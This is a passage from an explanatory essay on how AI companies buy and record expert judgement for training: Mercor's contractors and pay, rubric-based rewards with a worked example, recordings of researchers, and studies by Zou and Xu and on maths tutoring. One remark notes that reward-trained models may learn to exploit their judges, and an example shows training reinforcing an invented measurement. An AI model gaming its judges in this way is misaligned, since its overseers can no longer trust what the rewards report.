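The objection is that the two dates may move together. Models that reason badly about questions without clear answers are also worse at choosing research directions for building more powerful AI. Even if a dataset covers only philosophy, a company could reuse the technique elsewhere. The prompt "let's think step by step" began as a simple way to improve answers, and similar ideas later contributed to reasoning models. *Safetywashing* (2024) makes this criticism more generally, warning that the usual ways of choosing safety research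 can lead to topics that aren't distinct enough from general capabilities.

Some critics add that trust is a bigger obstacle than ability. If people can't tell whether a model is honest, they can't hand safety research over to it, however good its arguments are, so it would be better to work on trust directly. These critics also argue that anything that speeds up AI leaves less time for slower efforts such as legislation.

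Supporters reply that the overlap is small. Much AI research produces numbers that developers can train on directly, so they have little need for philosophical data. Moral philosophy overlaps even less, because a model can predict the world very well without having sensible views on what is good. A few speakers of a rare language could make models much better at that language without improving them at anything else, and a few philosophers might likewise improve models only at philosophy. Supporters also point out that most alignment research has some side effects of this kind.

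The work may also be unnecessary. Companies want AIs that can assess business strategies and creative designs, which are also hard to check, so Carlsmith expects these companies to put a lot of effort into evaluation in general. But he thinks their solutions could come too late, or only with much more powerful models that are more dangerous to rely on.

The steady rise of the index supports the view that ordinary progress will deliver this skill. The judge experiment is evidence that a small group can bring it forward, since a few hundred ratings made a large difference to an otherwise identical model. But that experiment measured only how well the model rated arguments. A team could test the claim about safety directly by comparing a model's scores on philosophy, programming and AI research before and after training it to write good arguments. If the AI research scores rose nearly as much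 as the philosophy scores, the dataset would be speeding up AI research as well as philosophy.

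## Buying and recording expert judgement

Cooper and colleagues' ratings of philosophical arguments took a few hundred hours. AI companies buy far more expert time than that every day, mostly through firms that recruit professionals and sell their work as training data. Mercor, one of the largest of these firms, says it pays its contractors more than $4 million a day. It has 30,000 contractors, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

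The demand for expert judgement comes from skills that a computer can't check. Chatbots trained on people's ratings became good at sounding clever but stayed unreliable, except at programming, where they could be trained with automatic tests. Nobody has an automatic test for a good financial analysis or a good advertisement, so AI companies started paying professionals to write down what makes one good.

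### What experts produce

The most detailed account of this work is *You Could Be Next*, a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine whose reporter interviewed more than 30 workers. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* quotes its opening, and 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, gives a Chinese version. The workers produce several kinds of data:

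| Product | What the expert does |
| --- | --- |
| Model answer, or "golden output" | Writes the ideal response to a request |
| Rubric | Lists what a good response must contain |
| Grades | Scores a model's responses against a rubric, or scores other people's rubrics |
| Reasoning trace | Explains every step towards the golden output, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself |
| Stumper | Finds a request that current models fail |
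| Simulated workplace | Plays a role in an invented company and produces its files |

To build a simulated workplace, a team gets its own email accounts, calendars and chat program, then writes a hundred or more documents about one business question. In one case, the question was whether a fictional mining company should go into data centres. A second team used the documents to set tasks that a model working inside the simulation failed, then wrote rubrics and golden outputs for them.

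The firms recruit from almost every profession, including chefs, archivists and police sergeants. One firm advertised for an expert in the humour of North American teenagers who could explain jokes "in clear, logical language", which is close to paying for tacit knowledge. Mercor also recruits generalists. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) quotes an email in which Mercor told a science journalist about a network of people who write prompts and reference answers and grade models' general reasoning.

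Experts' pay varies widely. In October 2026, recruiters offered up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to specialists in condensed-matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Mercor pays poets $150 an hour. The highest figure, $1,000 an hour, comes from the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

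Most contractors earn much less than that. About 30,000 people work through Mercor in a given week, so $4 million a day averages roughly $930 per person per week. That would be 21 hours of work at $45 an hour, the starting rate in one advertisement for copywriters. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found that one platform advertised $300 an hour for law, medicine and finance on 4 December 2026, while another advertised $24. Because rates vary so widely, the price of expert data is a poor guide to how much it helps a model.

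Working conditions may also lower the quality of the data. 科技迷M describes a retail specialist whose time to write each stumper was cut from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She began asking Copilot and ChatGPT how to change a request so that they would fail it, and had another chatbot make the result sound human. Data firms forbid this because they are selling human expertise, and their employees say they constantly struggle to filter out machine-written work. Monitoring software also prompts contractors to confirm they are still working after a few minutes without typing, although experts may well pause to think.

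### From a rubric to a reward

One rubric can score any number of attempts, whereas a golden output is a single example to imitate. Rubrics therefore make reinforcement learning possible on tasks with no automatic check. For example, the biologist who stopped her experiment on day two could write a task in which a model must recommend the next step from her plot and a description of the experiment.

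1. The biologist writes a list of criteria and gives each one a weight. Serious mistakes get negative weights.
2. The model in training writes several attempts.
3. A judge model reads each attempt and decides which criteria it meets.
4. A program adds the weights of those criteria and divides by the highest possible total.
5. The program compares each attempt with the group's average, as in DeepSeek-R1's training, and makes the above-average attempts more likely.

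If w_i is the weight of criterion i, and c_i is 1 when an attempt meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

r = Σ (w_i × c_i) / (the sum of the positive weights)

Here is how four attempts might score:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points out that the control group has drifted | 5 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recommends pausing the run | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
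| Proposes checking the incubator | 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cites a measurement that isn't in the plot | −4 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Advantage** | | 1.41 | 0.47 | −0.94 | −0.94 |

Attempt B invents a measurement and loses four points for it, but its reward is still above the average of 0.5. Training therefore makes all of B more likely, including the invented measurement. Attempt C gets 0.3 for recommending a pause without giving any reason. If every task came from a failing experiment, a model could learn to recommend a pause every time, so the biologist would also have to write tasks where the right choice is to carry on.

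A rubric also has the same gaps as its writer's explanation. The biologist could write the first criterion only because she worked out the cause a week later. On day two, she could have written only "notices that the curve looks wrong", and a judge model couldn't apply that criterion unless it could already recognise such a curve.

*Creative Quality Alignment* (Zou and Xu, 2026) objects more generally that a weighted sum scores qualities separately and ignores how they fit together. In a story, a character's psychology affects the plot, and the plot affects the tone. Zou and Xu had tried a rubric for fiction with six main qualities that branched into smaller ones. Annotators could see that a paragraph didn't work as a whole, but couldn't say which smaller quality was at fault.

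They conclude that every scheme of this kind is mathematically flawed, even one with only three qualities. That goes too far, because a rubric can include a criterion about the whole, as LMCA does with its overall score. But the judge model must then make that holistic judgement by itself, and the rubric was mainly meant to break the judgement into parts that are easier to check.

Measuring what expert rubrics contribute would require training three copies of one model on the same tasks. The first would get its rewards from a judge model with rubrics written by experts, the second from the same judge with rubrics written by a model, and the third from the judge alone. The third is needed because training with almost any sensible judge can help. In Tong and colleagues' tournament of research ideas, which used no rubrics, even a small judge without citation training produced most of the improvement.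 A company that compared its rubric-trained model only with the original would credit the rubrics with all of the improvement.

### Recording researchers at work

Someone who writes a reasoning trace for a data firm may already have the reference output on the screen. The trace is then a reconstruction, and it will probably leave out steps because of the expert blind spot. Another approach is to record the work as it happens.

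An early proposal urged alignment researchers to do this so that future models could learn how they work as well as what they conclude. It suggested four main sources:

- **Document histories.** Google Docs already stores every edit. A model could look at a half-finished draft and predict what the author will delete or add next.
- **Screens and keystrokes.** These would capture searches, code and abandoned attempts, but many researchers would find the recording intrusive.
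- **Meetings.** Researchers explain their ideas to each other and criticise them, so an hour of talk can contain a lot of reasoning.
- **Spoken commentary.** The researcher says what they are doing and why. Someone who had filmed himself working on a small research problem estimated that narrating would add 10–20% to his working time.

By the last estimate, narration could capture a lot of reasoning for little extra time. Suppose 100 researchers each narrated one hour of work a week for 50 weeks. This would add 500–1,000 hours in total, or at most about half a working year for one person. If they spoke for a third of each hour, at 150 words a minute, the recordings would contain about 20 million tokens. That is about eight times the middle estimate of 2.5 million for all the visible reasoning that a small field has published.

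Much of that speech would be routine, and some researchers may think less well while talking. Recording could also leak private conversations and unpublished results, and researchers might feel pressure to take part. According to the proposal, a model trained purely on imitation would probably level off at or below human ability, but would be less likely than a reward-trained model to learn to exploit its judges.

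At the time, the author knew of nobody in any science who was recording their own research to train a model. Alignment researchers still seem to have published no dataset of such recordings, and nobody seems to have tested what a model would learn from one.

The best evidence that such records help comes from AI agents, which can log all their work automatically. Pan and colleagues took their forks from such logs, and training on them improved a model's choices on new software tasks. A log of the biologist's month would have contained a similar fork, with the plot, her decision to stop, and the discovery about the incubator a week later, even if she never explained any of it.

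### An expert and a questioner

Recording alone doesn't make an expert say more than they normally would. *BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026) adds a second person to ask about the steps the expert leaves out. This questioner should know the field well enough to follow the conversation, but not so well that they take the same things for granted as the expert. The two talk as equals about one of the expert's decisions.

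When the expert jumps to a conclusion, the questioner asks how they reached it, offers a counterexample, or changes an unstated assumption and asks whether the decision would still stand. Zou and Xu then transcribe the conversation, divide it into separate judgements, and cut the small talk and minor questions. They keep the hesitations and changes of mind, which they think are especially useful for training.

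They tried the method on decisions about fiction, such as how to handle a plot turn in a detective story. Xu was the expert and Zou the questioner. They produced 20 reasoning traces from their conversations, and Xu wrote another 20 alone on the same topics. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all 40 from 1 to 5 without being told which came from conversations.

| Quality | From conversation | Written alone |
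| --- | --- | --- |
| Shows hesitation, trial and error, and self-correction | 4.80 | 1.30 |
| Leaves no gaps in the reasoning | 2.91 | 2.63 |
| States premises that experts take for granted | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Considers what would change if a premise were different | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Packs in information | 3.02 | 4.07 |

Zou and Xu emphasise the first row, where every trace from conversation beat every trace that Xu wrote alone. But people hesitate and correct themselves when they speak, and these hesitations and corrections were deliberately kept in the transcripts, so the format could account for most of the difference. The second and third rows are the real test of whether questioning overcomes the expert blind spot. The difference in the second row was too small to be statistically reliable, and the difference in the third was practically zero.

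The experiment didn't include Xu talking into a recorder alone. If those transcripts scored as well as the conversations, speech would be enough without a questioner. The experiment also had only one pair of people, who invented the method, so we can't tell how well other pairs would do. Zou and Xu suggest that a questioner trained in this kind of probing might get better results on the qualities that hardly changed.

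### A hundred conversations about fiction

In the companion study, Zou and Xu fine-tuned an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on about 100 such traces, which took less than six minutes on one processor. They tested it on 20 pairs of options for a decision in a story, each with one good and one bad option. They used the model's probabilities to calculate how strongly the context pointed to each option, then subtracted the bad option's score from the good one's.

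The average difference rose from 14.37 before training to 23.94 after (p = 0.041). It did not change significantly on 20 similar pairs about factual matters. This fits the idea that a small set of traces can sharpen one kind of judgement without affecting others.

The evidence is weaker than the p-value of 0.04 suggests, because Zou and Xu tested seven checkpoints from the same training run and then chose the one with the best result. If the training had no effect and the seven tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be about 25%. Since the checkpoints shared a run, the tests were not independent and the true chance is lower, but still above 4%. The difference was positive at all seven checkpoints, which is mildly encouraging.

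Zou and Xu argue that a language model uses the same probabilities to judge text as to write it, so learning to appreciate good fiction should automatically improve its writing. If so, training should raise the probability the model assigns to good published fiction. Instead, its average log-probability per token on 20 literary passages fell from −2.89 to −3.70, slightly more than on factual text. They attribute this to a general narrowing of the model's output towards the style of the training data. That is plausible, but better judgement of paired options still didn't carry over to the probabilities from which the model writes.

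Nobody rated the stories the model wrote. In early trials, similar models kept answering in dialogue even when the prompt asked for prose, which suggests they had learned the format at least as well as the judgement. The study also didn't train a model on traces Xu had written alone, so it can't show whether the conversations were worth the effort.

### Learning from what experts do

Perhaps experts don't need to explain themselves. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* tested whether a model can work out the method behind experts' behaviour and then teach it to people. The experts were maths tutors for children in first to fifth grade. The researchers used short conversations that each ended with a child's mistake, along with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's better one.

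They showed GPT-4o 320 of these conversations and asked it to write down the steps that expert teachers follow, and it listed eight. For comparison, they used a three-step guide from an earlier project in which researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about their thinking.

They then recruited people who had never tutored maths and gave each of them one of several guides, or none. They kept the answers of 456 people, who each replied to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring it was, and the researchers compared the average with the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

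| Guide | Experts' lead over novices |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the conversations, limited to three | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the conversations, with no limit | −0.09 |

With the last guide, the novices scored about as well as the experts. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.78 to 0.61, so the novices could have been somewhat better or worse. This guide's 0.52-point advantage over the experts' own guide was more certain.

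Most of that advantage was in how caring the replies were, and the difference in usefulness wasn't statistically significant. The second step in GPT-4o's guide was to acknowledge the student's effort, and about 60% of the replies from novices who used it began with a phrase like "Good try". The interview guide listed encouragement as only one of ten strategies. GPT-4o's guide may therefore have been easier to follow, and didn't necessarily contain deeper knowledge. Experts could surely have said "start by praising the effort" if asked the right question, so this part of their skill was probably unstated rather than tacit.

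A judge model might give high scores for polite phrasing alone, so the researchers also asked eight experienced tutors to rate some of the replies. Their ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall, and more closely on caring than on usefulness. The main results held when other models did the scoring.

In a second experiment, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself with the help of each guide. Its own guide again did better than the interview guide, by 0.25 points. But general tips from a college web page, which weren't about maths, worked about as well overall. GPT-4o's guide produced more useful replies than those tips, but not more caring ones. So the conversations contained some knowledge specific to maths tutoring, though it made little difference to the total score.

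This study supports both sides of the argument about curation. It suggests that experts may not need to explain their reasoning, since a model can infer a usable method from what they do. Similarly, the philosophical judge model learned from scores alone, and models that predicted journal prestige did better without written reasoning. If this holds more widely, the reasoning traces that companies commission may be worth less than plain records of experts' decisions, which are also cheaper to make.

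But someone still had to collect the conversations, because without them GPT-4o's guide was no better than the experts' own, even though its pretraining text must have included plenty of advice on teaching. With only one to three conversations, the model's replies scored near or below the experts' replies, and they scored consistently higher only when it had more. Capability mattered too, because Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, gained nothing from guides it wrote from the same conversations.

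Tutoring is also an easy case because the expert responds in words, and each reply immediately follows the mistake that prompted it. A record of the biologist's decisions would need to include the plots she looked at, the runs she let continue, and enough background for a model to learn why she let those runs continue and not others.

### What the spending shows

All this buying doesn't prove that models need the data to learn expert judgement, though the people who sell it encourage that view. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Mercor co-founder Brendan Foody discusses why AI companies need rubrics more than raw text. He may be right, and he probably knows more than most people about what the companies order, but he has a financial interest because Mercor sells rubrics. Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in 2025 and later at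 $20 billion, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*.

The buyers have no such reason to exaggerate, and they keep buying, so they must expect some benefit, though it could be small. At the physicists' rate of $170 an hour, the roughly 360 hours of rating behind LMCA would cost about $61,000, and Mercor pays its contractors about 65 times that in a single day. When data is this cheap, a company might buy it on a modest chance that it helps, or because a competitor might be buying it too.

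Companies may use some of the data only to evaluate models. Advisor Perspectives notes that they use rubrics for both training and evaluation. Even a company that was certain scaling would produce good legal reasoning would need lawyers to judge when it had.

The demand for stumpers is also ambiguous. It shows that current models still fail at tasks professionals can do, and that companies evidently think examples of those failures are worth paying for. But contractors find stumpers hard to write, and next year's model might easily solve a task that this year's model fails, even if nobody trains on it. A company could test this by keeping some stumpers out of training and giving them to its next model. If the model solved them, it didn't need to train on those particular stumpers, although it might have learned from similar tasks.

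The industry already divides its data by profession, which would allow a better experiment. A developer could choose half of the professions at random, train one copy of a model with their data and another without it, then test both on every profession. If the model learns only specific skills from the data, the first copy should be ahead only in the professions it trained on. If the data works as broad training that generalises, which is how Amodei describes Anthropic's practice environments, the first copy should also be ahead in the others. If the two copies did about equally well everywhere, the purchases would have added little to what the model could already do.

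AI companies have the data and computing power to test this, and may well have done so privately, but they seldom publish comparisons of models trained with and without the data they buy. The contractors can't supply the missing information, because their contracts forbid them to describe their work in any detail and the firms that hire them usually don't tell them which company the data is for.
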